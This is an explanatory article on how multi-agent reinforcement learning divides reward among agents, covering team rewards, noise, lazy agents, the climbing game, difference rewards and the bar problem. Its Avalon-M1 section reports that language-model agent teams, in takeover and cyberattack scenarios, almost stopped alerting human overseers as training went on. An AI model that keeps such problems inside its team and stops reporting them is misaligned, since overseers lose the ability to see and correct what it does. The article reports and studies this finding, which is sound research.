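# How much of the team's reward one agent is trained on: team rewards, difference rewards, counterfactual baselines, value decomposition and team spirit

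## Whose reward an agent learns from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts towards behaviour that brought in more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect how the others fare. The agents might be cars at a junction, routers on a network, or units fighting side by side in a video game. The designer writes the reward functions, and so has to decide whether each agent should learn from its own results, everybody's, or some mixture.

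Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, framed this as a design problem. The designer is given a "world utility", which scores the behaviour of the whole system, and each agent runs its own learning algorithm on a private utility. The task is to choose private utilities that produce a high world utility when the agents do well by them. A careless choice can lead to the tragedy of the commons, where every agent pursues its own gain and the system as a whole does badly. Regulators of human economies face a similar problem, but they can only add penalties to the preferences people already have, while the designer of artificial agents can choose the utilities from scratch.

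An *individual reward* is the reward recorded for one agent's own results, before any sharing. A *team reward* is a single number, the same for every agent, that scores what the whole team achieved. Some environments supply only a team reward. In football, for example, a goal counts for the whole team, and the rules don't assign the left back a share of it. Other environments supply both kinds. In a grid-world task designed by Malenfant and Richards, each agent earns an individual reward for unlocking its own door, and all the agents earn a larger collective reward if every door is opened. There is only one key, so agents have to put it down for others to use.

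### A game with two agents

A much smaller example shows why it matters whose reward an agent learns from. Two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to gather or help. Gathering brings in resources directly. Helping makes the other agent's gathering far more productive but leaves little for the helper, and if both help, there is no gathering to improve. Each cell lists agent 1's reward first.

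| | Agent 2 gathers | Agent 2 helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 gathers** | 3, 3 (team 6) | 8, 1 (team 9) |
| **Agent 1 helps** | 1, 8 (team 9) | 2, 2 (team 4) |

Suppose each agent learns from its individual reward alone. If agent 2 gathers, agent 1 gets 3 by gathering and 1 by helping. If agent 2 helps, agent 1 gets 8 by gathering and 2 by helping. Gathering is better in both cases (game theorists call such an action *dominant*), and by symmetry the same holds for agent 2. So both gather and the team earns 6, although it would have earned 9 if one of them had helped.

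This game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both end up worse off when both defect, but it is not the same game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a strict social dilemma by three conditions: cooperation by any player always raises the group's total, each player always does better individually by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. Only the second condition holds here. Adding a second helper lowers the team's total from 9 to 4, and two helpers get 2 each, while two gatherers get 3 each. The team does best with exactly one helper, but that helper gets 1, less than the 3 it would have got if both had gathered. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) had this sort of case in mind when they wrote in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that individual rewards often fail to get agents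 "to sacrifice for the greater good".

### How an agent learns from reward

The game above is over after one move. Most environments run for many steps. At each step $t$ the environment is in some state $s$, every agent sees part of that state and takes an action $u$, and the actions together determine the rewards and the next state. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each situation; in current work a neural network usually computes it. Training aims to raise the *return*, which adds up the rewards from now on and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

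$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

One family of methods raises the expected return by following its slope, the *policy gradient*. In its simplest form, an algorithm called REINFORCE, the gradient is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(u_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to nudge those parameters so that the action just taken becomes more likely. The formula multiplies the nudge by the return that followed, so actions with high returns gain probability at the expense of actions with low ones. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the training program runs the agents some number of times and averages over what happened.

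Raw returns make a poor training signal. If every return falls between 100 and 110, every action looks good when the agent tries it, and it takes many samples to find out which actions are better. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the return, a reference level for what the agent could have expected anyway. As long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action, subtracting it does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and a push common to all of them cancels out.

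The baseline commonly comes from a *critic*, a learned estimate of future reward used during training to judge actions. A critic estimates either the value $V(s)$, which is the expected return from state $s$, or the action-value $Q(s,u)$, which is the expected return after taking action $u$ in that state. The *advantage*, $A(s,u) = Q(s,u) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than the baseline. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) using a critic's estimates. Q-learning instead learns $Q$ directly, without a separate policy, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration.

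During a real task, each agent may see only its own surroundings, but training often takes place in a simulator, where the full state is available. Foerster and colleagues therefore use *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which the critic can use all available information because it is needed only during training, while each policy uses only what its own agent has observed.

Designers also save effort by letting all the agents use one network. This does not by itself share any reward. When agent 1 acts, the update multiplies the nudge for agent 1's action by agent 1's return, which includes agent 2's reward only if the designer has put it there. But using one network can make the agents too alike. If both agents in the game above follow an identical policy and help with probability $q$, the team's expected reward is $6 + 6q - 8q^2$. This peaks at 7.125 when $q = 3/8$,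 well short of the 9 the team gets when exactly one agent helps. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) adds a label for the agent's identity to each observation, so that one network can distinguish the agents and produce a gatherer and a helper.

### The agent boundary

The designer's choice can now be written down. Let $R_j$ be the return from agent $j$'s individual rewards, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of agent $j$'s reward in agent $i$'s objective. Training pushes up

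$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_{ij} R_j\Big]$$

and the row of numbers $(w_{i1}, w_{i2}, \dots, w_{in})$ is agent $i$'s *agent boundary*: it fixes which agents' rewards enter the objective, and with what weights. (These have nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network.) The table gives agent 1's row under three arrangements, with the value of its objective in two outcomes of the game.

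| Arrangement | Agent 1's row | Both gather | Only agent 1 helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Equal share | (½, ½) | 3 | 4.5 |
| Partial blend | (¾, ¼) | 3 | 2.75 |

When the agents share rewards equally, an agent gets more reward by helping a gatherer than by gathering alongside it. In the partial blend shown, the agent receives a quarter of its partner's reward, which is not quite enough to make it choose helping.

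Giving each agent the sum of the two agents' rewards, a row of weights (1, 1), ranks outcomes in the same order as giving it their average, a row of (½, ½). The sum is twice as large, which affects the size of the learning algorithm's steps but not which behaviour is best. If the environment supplies only a team reward, there are no individual rewards to weight, and each agent's objective is the team's.

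The same rows appear elsewhere under other names. Willis and colleagues study agents that keep a proportion $s$ of their own reward and divide the rest equally among the others, which for $n$ agents gives a weight of $s$ on oneself and $(1-s)/(n-1)$ on everyone else. At $s = 1/n$ every agent receives the group's average. They also allow uneven sharing. In one of their games three players sit in a circle and each can help only the next one round; there it makes sense for agent 1 to have a row like (¾, ¼, 0), with a stake in the player it can affect and none in the third. (Their own matrix lists where each player's reward goes. A row here lists what comes in, so when the sharing is lopsided one is the transpose of the other.)

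Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, draws new rows of weights for every episode. Baker distinguishes *hard teams*, whose members share reward equally, from *soft teams*, whose members may weight a teammate's reward more or less than their own, and observes that most multi-agent research has used hard teams. The weights in Baker's experiments are never negative, though the notation allows negative weights, which would train an agent to harm another.

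### What the objective contains, and how noisy its estimate is

Discussions of credit in teams often conflate the *objective* with the *estimator*. The objective is the quantity that training tries to increase, and the row of weights describes it. The estimator is the noisy signal, computed from samples, that training uses to increase the objective. A method can change either one, with quite different consequences.

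To see the difference in numbers, suppose both agents choose each action half the time and agent 1 learns from its individual reward. A single parameter controls agent 1's probability of gathering through a logistic function. The nudge is +½ whenever it gathers and −½ whenever it helps. Agent 1's average reward is 3.5, which can serve as the baseline.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Gradient sample | With baseline 3.5 |
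|---|---|---|---|
| gathers, gathers | 3 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| gathers, helps | 8 | 4 | 2.25 |
| helps, gathers | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| helps, helps | 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | 3.5 | **1** | **1** |

Both columns average 1, so on average they push agent 1 equally hard towards gathering. The baseline reduces the variance of the samples from 3.9 to 0.8 without changing the objective, but some noise remains. In the first row, agent 1 gathers, which is always its better action, yet the update pushes it slightly away from gathering because agent 2 happened not to help. Part of the feedback agent 1 receives on its own choice therefore reflects agent 2's choice, and with twenty agents exploring at once, most of it would reflect the choices of others.

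Changing the row of weights changes the true gradient, which no baseline or number of extra samples can do. If agent 2 always gathers, the true gradient for agent 1 is 0.5 under individual reward, towards gathering, and −0.375 under an equal share, towards helping.

The two questions interact in practice. Widening an agent's boundary usually brings its objective closer to what the designer cares about, but it also adds reward that the agent had no part in producing, and this second effect can outweigh the first. In *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents learn from a mix of their own reward and the total for all agents, and training went better the more weight their own reward received. The paper's tentative explanation is that the total gave each agent too little guidance. Because training runs stop after a finite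 number of samples, two methods with the same objective may well end up with different behaviour.

The boundary matters for safety because training reinforces only those effects that reach rewards inside it. If agent 2's reward has zero weight in agent 1's objective, agent 1 can help agent 2 or ruin it and receive the same update, unless the consequences affect agent 1's own reward. Safety researchers have studied the same property over time under the name *myopia*. A myopic agent gains nothing from what happens in later rounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested for it with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step, so a learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect. *Partial Agency* makes a similar argument about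 prediction. If one answer happens to make the next question easier, the later gain does not specially reinforce whatever produced the earlier answer. Neither work is about teammates' rewards, so this is only an analogy, but a zero weight excludes a teammate's reward much as a zero discount factor excludes the next step's. A zero weight is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Krueger and colleagues' supposedly myopic agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves under population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, and plain Q-learning did the same in three of five runs. By the same reasoning, a designer who trains agents on individual reward but keeps whichever ones score best as a team is still selecting for team reward. Krueger and colleagues also point out that the behaviour may occur by accident, even without an incentive.

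Researchers in cooperative reinforcement learning have come up with five answers to the designer's question.

- Give every agent the whole team reward, and leave each to find out from experience which part of it was its own doing.
- Pay each agent a *difference reward*: the team reward minus what the team would have earned had that agent taken some fixed default action or been absent.
- Keep the team reward as the objective but subtract a *counterfactual baseline*, the critic's average value over one agent's possible actions with the other agents' actions held fixed.
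- Use *value decomposition*, which learns one value function per agent such that together they reproduce the team's value.
- Blend each agent's own reward with the team's average, as OpenAI did in OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, with a number between 0 and 1 that it called *team spirit*.

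## Giving every agent the whole team reward

The simplest of the five approaches is to train every agent on the whole team reward. If the environment gives each agent its own reward, every agent is trained on the sum of those rewards, each with a weight of 1.

The main argument for giving every agent the whole team reward is that the designer wants the team to do well. Any other objective is a stand-in, and agents may do well on it while the team does badly. When every agent gets the whole team reward, none can gain by making the team do worse. The best joint behaviour is also stable, because no agent could get more by departing from it alone. In the game of gathering and helping, both agents get 9 when exactly one of them helps, and the helper would get only 6 if it went back to gathering.

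With a team reward, the designer also doesn't have to decide how much credit for a goal belongs to the scorer, the player who passed, and the player who drew a defender away. That split is hard to model, and a designer who sets it by hand and gets it wrong trains the agents on the wrong objective.

Finally, a team reward encourages an agent to help its teammates even when it gains nothing itself. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of four copies of a small language model. Each copy received one private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete list in order. An agent that announced its number helped only its teammates. Teams trained on a team reward solved 93% of new problems, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. With individual reward, more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before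 sending their own, and many ended up never sending them. Individual reward did about as well as team reward in a second task, where the agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Jha and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the silence of the individually rewarded agents is what we would expect from their incentives.

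### How noise grows with the team

The cost of a shared number is that most of it comes from other agents. Suppose that $n$ agents act independently and that the team reward is a sum, $R = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n$, where $X_j$ depends only on agent $j$'s action and has variance $\sigma^2$. Agent $i$ learns by REINFORCE, with the average team reward as its baseline. Let $s_i$ be the nudge towards the action it just took, and let $\tilde{X}_j$ be the amount by which $X_j$ differs from its average. One sample of agent $i$'s gradient is then

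$$g_i = s_i \tilde{X}_i + s_i \sum_{j \neq i} \tilde{X}_j$$

The second term averages zero, because the teammates' deviations average zero and have nothing to do with agent $i$'s choice. So the average gradient is exactly what agent $i$ would get from its own contribution. The variance is larger:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_i) = \mathrm{Var}(s_i \tilde{X}_i) + \mathbb{E}[s_i^2]\,(n-1)\,\sigma^2$$

Every extra teammate adds the same amount to the second term and nothing to the average gradient.

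Suppose each agent chooses with equal probability between a useful action, which adds 1 to the team reward, and a useless one, which adds 0. The nudge is +½ for the useful action and −½ for the useless one. Agent $i$'s own part of the sample is always ¼, since it is either ½ × ½ or (−½) × (−½). The teammates' part has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}/4$.

| Agents | Signal | Noise (standard deviation) | Episodes needed to cut the noise to a tenth of the signal |
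|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 900 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10,000 |

The noise grows with the square root of the number of teammates, so the number of episodes needed grows in direct proportion to the number of teammates. Giving each agent the team's average reward instead of the total doesn't help, because averaging shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

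This calculation assumes that every agent is still exploring. Once the teammates settle on fixed actions, their contributions are constant and the baseline removes them. If contributions rise and fall together, for instance because some tasks are easier than others, the variance can grow with the square of the team size. A baseline that depends on the task can remove the variance caused by differences between tasks, but not the variance caused by the teammates' own choices.

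Noise is less of a problem when the agents share one network. Each episode then contains $n$ attempts at the same decision, and the update adds the $n$ nudges together. In the example above, the signal rises to $n/4$ and the noise to $\sqrt{n(n-1)/8}$, so even in a very large team the noise is only about 1.4 times the signal. This assumes that all the agents face the same choice, and the benefit shrinks as they take on different roles. The agents in Jha and colleagues' paper share a network, but the paper still lists a noisier training signal among the reasons coordination gets harder in larger teams.

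### Spurious reward and the lazy agent

More samples eventually average out noise, but they help less when the noise has a pattern the agent cannot see. Sunehag and colleagues use the term *spurious reward* for reward that an agent receives because of something a teammate did out of its sight. Suppose a warehouse robot tries the left-hand aisle early in training, when its teammates drop most of their parcels, and the right-hand aisle later, when they have improved. The right-hand aisle will look better even if the two are identical, and the robot cannot correct this mistake until it tries the left-hand aisle again. To the robot, the environment seems to have changed, because its teammates are part of that environment and are also learning.

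A *lazy agent* is one that learns to do little because its exploration would lower the team reward that a teammate earns. Sunehag and colleagues illustrate this with two footballers whose team reward is the number of goals, one of whom has become a better scorer than the other. Suppose the better player scores from one shot in three and the weaker from one in ten. When the weaker player shoots, it uses up a chance that its teammate would have been more likely to score from. This lowers the team reward on average, so training discourages the weaker player from shooting.

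The update is correct for the players' present abilities, and a larger sample would only confirm it. But the weaker player loses the practice that might have made it a good scorer, so the team has one striker when it could have had two. Under individual reward, the weaker player would have kept shooting, because one goal in ten attempts earns it more than passing does. It would also have wasted chances, so neither reward is right at every stage of training.

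In their value decomposition experiments, Sunehag and colleagues observed the lazy agent when a single central learner controlled both players. They expect both problems to get worse in larger teams, because most of the reward then has little to do with any one agent and the number of joint actions a central learner faces grows exponentially. Sharing network weights between the players partly remedies laziness, since the weaker player then also has whatever the better one learns.

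### Miscoordination in a three-by-three game

Two equally skilled agents can also miss the best outcome in a game with no hidden information. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied what they called the climbing game. Agent A picks a column, agent B picks a row, and both receive the number in the cell. Each average is what an action earns while the other agent still chooses at random.

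| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **B plays b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **B plays b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **A's average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best outcome for both agents is 11, which they get by playing a0 and b0 together. But each of these actions earns low rewards at first, because a partner that is still exploring often plays an action that makes the team's reward −30. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the agents first settled on a2 and b2, which gives 5. B then learned that b1 gives 6 when A plays a2, and A learned that a1 gives 7 when B plays b1. They stayed at that pair. If A then tries a0 alone, or B tries b0 alone, the team gets −30, so they would have to switch at the same moment. For A to prefer a0 to its other actions, B would have to play b0 more than about 77% of the time,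 assuming it otherwise plays b1.

Better information about the payoffs doesn't solve this. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that learn only the value of their own actions with agents that observe their partner and learn all nine payoffs. The second group did little better, because each agent still weighed the payoffs by what its partner usually did. Both kinds almost certainly end in an *equilibrium*, a pair of actions from which neither agent gains by changing only its own action, but it need not be the best one. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for policy gradients. A critic that has learned the whole table gives, on average, the same gradient as a critic that has learned only the values of one agent's own actions.

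The trap gets worse as the team grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version for $n$ agents with three actions each. The team earns $n$ if everyone picks the first action, nothing if only some do, and $n/2$ if nobody does. While the others choose at random, an agent earns $n(1/3)^{n-1}$ on average from the first action and $(n/2)(2/3)^{n-1}$ from either of the two safe actions. The average reward for a safe action is therefore $2^{n-2}$ times that for the first action, which makes them equal with two agents and the safe action 16 times better with six.

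Claus and Boutilier got better results by changing how the agents explored. They had agents favour actions that would bring a high reward if the partner played the matching action, taking into account how likely the partner was to do so. In a related game with heavy penalties for a mismatch, this led to the best outcome every time. The method requires agents that can observe one another's actions. It doesn't change the reward, which wasn't the cause of the problem. Researchers still test algorithms on the climbing game. *QSIM* (2026) uses it to see whether a learning algorithm can avoid settling for the reward of 7.

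### Best, sum or average

When each agent can succeed or fail separately, the team reward could be the best individual score, the sum of the scores or their average. If one agent in a team of four finds the answer, these are 1, 1 and ¼. If all four find it, they are 1, 4 and 1.

Jha and colleagues reward a team according to its best agent's result. The team gets 0 if every agent fails and 1 if at least one succeeds, minus up to a quarter depending on how much of its text allowance it used. They argue that a sum would give larger teams more reward merely for being larger, whereas under their rule extra agents raise the reward only if they contribute something. An average would reward each agent for being right itself, so they expect it would lead agents to work out the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus.

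The choice of reward affects how agents search. Suppose, for example, that one method solves 60% of problems and another solves 30%, independently of the first, and that two agents using the same method succeed or fail together.

| | Best | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the stronger method | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| One agent uses each method | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Rewarding the best outcome encourages agents to try different things, while the other two encourage them all to do whatever is most likely to succeed. Rewarding the best outcome suits a search where one success is enough, but it would be a poor choice when each agent's success matters, such as when several robots each have a delivery to make. It also doesn't discourage idleness. If a teammate is going to succeed anyway, an agent that writes nothing slightly raises the reward by reducing the amount of text.

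The objection to the sum is about teams of different sizes, since in a team of fixed size the sum and the average differ only in scale. Jha and colleagues trained only teams of four, and none of them on a sum or an average, so their account of what each would produce is a prediction.

### Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether language models can learn as a team without dividing credit. Its model has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. On each task, one copy of the model leads and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with the same weights. Training sums the rewards that all the copies earn and compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task. This gives a single advantage, which applies to all the text that the copies wrote. When a team succeeds, a specialist that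 did nothing useful therefore gets the same advantage as the one that solved the problem.

Besides rewarding the team's result, Zarov and colleagues subtracted small amounts for faulty use of tools and penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed. The second penalty removed the option of letting one agent do everything.

Over 200 steps, training raised the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training, taken across four team sizes, from 46.3% to 51.8%. The finished model scored higher with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Its score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on a set of advanced mathematical proofs and from 38.1% to 42.5% on a finance benchmark, but fell from 48.3% to 41.6% on a coding benchmark of work in a computer terminal.

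Much of this advantage came from doing more computation. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep thinking until it had written as much as the whole team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's gain, pooled over the 11 benchmarks where the team was ahead. Eight agents that worked separately, with a ninth run of the model to pick the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The team had a clearer advantage in speed. By the paper's estimate, it reached similar scores in about a third of the single agent's time.

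An undivided team reward can train a large model to work in a team of nine, even though little of the signal concerns any one agent. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with divided credit, so it is unknown whether that would have done better. To counter the noise, they raised the batch size from 200 to as much as 900 over the run, and they still consider that small for such a variable signal. The signal varies partly because of the number of agents, but also because tasks can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) and each batch covers many kinds of task. The researchers doubt the method would be enough by itself for teams of hundreds.

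#### What the agents learned to do

Over training, the share of teams in which at least one copy reviewed another's work and gave a verdict rose from 40% to 67%. The share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. A shared reward gives agents a reason to do both, since catching a teammate's mistake benefits every agent. However, Zarov and colleagues did not compare this with training on individual rewards, so the same habits might have appeared without sharing the reward.

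They also did not find that the model became more cooperative in general. In a stag hunt, eight players each choose between a safe payoff and a larger one that requires at least six of them to take the risk. The share who took the risk fell from 98% to 56% over training, and players increasingly justified the safe choice by citing doubts about the others. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, contributions peaked at 81% of what players had, fell to 31% and recovered to about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed above 90% throughout.

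Zarov and colleagues then put the agents in three scenarios where something had gone wrong and they could report it to a human authority. They ran each scenario 30 times at each stage of training.

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control away from a human committee | None in any run | Every run | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
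| Other agents press them to join a cyberattack | None in any run | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |
| A company wants its engineers to sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |

The agents kept refusing to do harm, but in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios they almost stopped alerting anyone outside the team. The whistleblowing figure fell and then recovered, and its net change over training was not statistically significant. For most of training, the agents still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but this fell to 70% by step 200.

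Zarov and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though they say their experiments do not isolate the cause. Their suggestion fits the idea of an agent boundary. A team reward widens the boundary to include every teammate but not the human overseer, and reporting takes time away from rewarded work. But the same would be true of a single agent trained on its own results, and Zarov and colleagues did not train one on the same tasks for comparison. The decline could be due to the shared reward, the long training on tasks without an overseer, or some combination. They plan to test one of these possibilities by adding a reward for reporting to people outside the team.

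## Difference rewards: paying each agent for what it adds

Much of a team reward would have been the same whatever a particular agent did. A *difference reward* subtracts that part. Write $G(a)$ for the team reward when the agents take the joint action $a$, and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The difference reward for agent $i$ is

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

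where $c_i$ is the *default action* that replaces the agent's own, such as standing still or being absent, while everyone else does exactly what they did.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. They wanted many learning agents to run large systems, such as communication networks, with little central control. They looked for private rewards with two properties.

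### Factored and learnable rewards

An agent's reward is *factored* if any change of its own action that raises its reward also raises the team reward. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, require this to hold in both directions. For a single round of play, a private reward $g_i$ is factored if

$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

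for every pair of actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$ and everything the others might do.

The factored condition concerns what happens when one agent changes its own action while the others keep theirs. It allows an agent to lower a teammate's private reward, as long as the team gains overall. A weaker condition, that the team reward goes up whenever every agent becomes better off, is not enough. Individual rewards meet it automatically if the team reward is their sum. In Wolpert and Tumer's example of rush-hour traffic, a change that got everyone home sooner would also reduce total travel time, but no driver can change everyone's route at once, and drivers who each try to get home quickly still jam the road.

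The other property is *learnability*: how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own actions compared with everyone else's. Wolpert and colleagues measure it as a ratio of slopes,

$$\lambda_i(g_i) = \frac{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_{-i} \rVert}$$

so a high value means that the agent can easily detect the effect of what it did. The team reward is factored by definition, but its learnability falls as the team grows. A reward that depended on nothing but the agent's own action would have infinite learnability, but it usually wouldn't be factored. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, report that in general no choice of rewards makes a system factored and also gives every agent infinite learnability. The practical aim is therefore to find a factored reward that is as learnable as possible.

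Wolpert and Tumer's name for the difference reward with a fixed default is the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. They also proposed the *aristocrat utility*, which subtracts an average over everything the agent might have done:

$$AU_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{c} f(c)\, G(c, a_{-i})$$

Here $f(c)$ is the probability the designer assigns to action $c$, often taken from the agent's current policy. Under approximations that Tumer and Wolpert consider benign, this reward has the highest learnability of all rewards that subtract from the team reward a term the agent's action cannot change. It takes more computation than a fixed default, because it requires the team reward for every action available to the agent instead of just one extra value. COMA, by Foerster and colleagues, applies the same averaging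 to a critic's estimates.

### Incentives in a single round

Suppose agent $i$ switches from $a_i'$ to $a_i$ while its teammates' actions stay the same. Its difference reward changes by

$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

because the subtracted term, $G(c_i, a_{-i})$, is the same in both cases and cancels. The agent gains exactly what the team gains, so the difference reward is factored whatever the default. The same argument covers the aristocrat utility, provided that $f$ does not depend on which action the agent happened to take.

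The table gives agent 1's reward under each scheme in the game of gathering and helping. The last column uses the aristocrat utility with equal probabilities.

| Teammate | Agent 1 | Team reward | Default: gather | Default: help | Aristocrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gathers | gathers | 6 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| gathers | helps | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| helps | gathers | 9 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| helps | helps | 4 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

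In every column, helping is worth 3 more than gathering when the other agent gathers, and 5 less when the other agent helps. Changing the default raises or lowers the values of helping and gathering by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

A reward computed separately for each agent may look like an individual reward, but the agent boundary is as wide as under a team reward. If the team reward is the sum of individual rewards $r_j$, then

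$$D_i(a) = \sum_j \big[ r_j(a_i, a_{-i}) - r_j(c_i, a_{-i}) \big]$$

The bracket is zero for any teammate whose reward agent $i$ cannot affect, and is the full change in reward for the others. When agent 1 helps a gatherer instead of gathering, its own reward falls from 3 to 1 and its teammate's rises from 3 to 8. The difference reward is −2 + 5 = 3, so the agent gives up some of its own reward for a teammate exactly when it would under a team reward.

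For the same reason, difference rewards don't help agents escape from a poor equilibrium. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, two agents who have settled on a pair of actions worth 7 would lose 37 points if only one of them switched to its action in the best pair, whether they were trained on the team reward or a difference reward.

How much difference rewards reduce noise depends on how separate the agents' contributions are. When contributions simply add up, as in the earlier example of 101 agents, the aristocrat utility removes all the noise from teammates, because their contributions are the same in both terms and cancel.

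In the gathering game, the aristocrat utility barely reduces noise. If both agents choose at random and the designer subtracts each signal's own average, the variance of agent 1's gradient samples is 1.06 with the team reward and 1.00 with the aristocrat utility. Whether agent 1 should help depends on what its teammate is doing at that moment, and subtracting a term that ignores agent 1's own action cannot remove that dependence. A poorly chosen default can also add noise. With either fixed default the variance is 2.00, so here the difference reward makes learning noisier than the team reward does.

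### Potential games and Clarke payments

Difference rewards turn a single-round problem into a *potential game*, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward when that agent alone changes its action. Here the potential is the team reward. If the agents take turns switching to actions that increase their own rewards, each switch also raises the team reward, so they can never return to an earlier joint action. With finitely many joint actions, they eventually have to stop, and at that point no agent can raise the team reward alone. Wolpert and Tumer prove a similar result for factored systems in general, showing that every equilibrium is a local maximum of the world utility.

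The maximum is local because it only rules out improvements that one agent can make alone, and the climbing game shows how far it can be from the best outcome. The argument also requires the agents to take turns. If two gatherers both notice that helping would add 3 and switch at once, the team's reward drops from 6 to 4.

Economists had already used a similar subtraction to get people to tell the truth. In Edward Clarke's 1971 scheme, people report how much each option is worth to them, the authority chooses the option with the highest total, and each person pays for the loss their presence causes the others. Say a town can build a pool or a park. Ann values the pool at 5, while Ben and Carla value the park at 2 each. The town builds the pool, which has the higher total. Without Ann it would have built the park, which is worth 4 to the other two, so Ann pays 4 and gains 1, which is the total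 value with her (5) minus the total value without her (4). Ann's report cannot change the amount subtracted, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

A difference reward has the same form, with the agent's absence as the default, but it keeps the teammates' actions as they were, whereas Clarke's scheme makes a new decision that suits the remaining people. Clarke's aim was to get people to report honestly, while Wolpert and Tumer design the agents themselves and are concerned with whether those agents can learn.

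### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested difference rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. B. Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the team reward. This amount is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills. There are four times as many agents as the bar can hold comfortably over the week.

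The researchers compared three rewards. The first was the team reward, summed over all seven nights. The second divided each night's reward equally among that night's visitors. The third was a difference reward whose default was not going to the bar at all. They averaged the learning curves over 50 runs and described a typical outcome after 2,000 weeks.

| Reward | Team reward in the typical outcome | Attendance |
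|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 3.25 | spread evenly, about 24 a night |
| Team reward | 6.01 | between the other two in quality |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | 6 on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh |

The team reward is highest when six agents attend each good night and the other 132 all attend the one remaining night. Equal division doesn't keep them there, because an agent in the crowd earns practically nothing and could earn 0.31 by becoming the seventh visitor on a good night. Agents therefore keep moving until every night is equally bad. Under the difference reward, an agent that joins a good night as the seventh visitor earns −0.027, because it lowers the team reward by that much. Staying in the crowd lowers the team reward by less than a millionth, so the agent stays.

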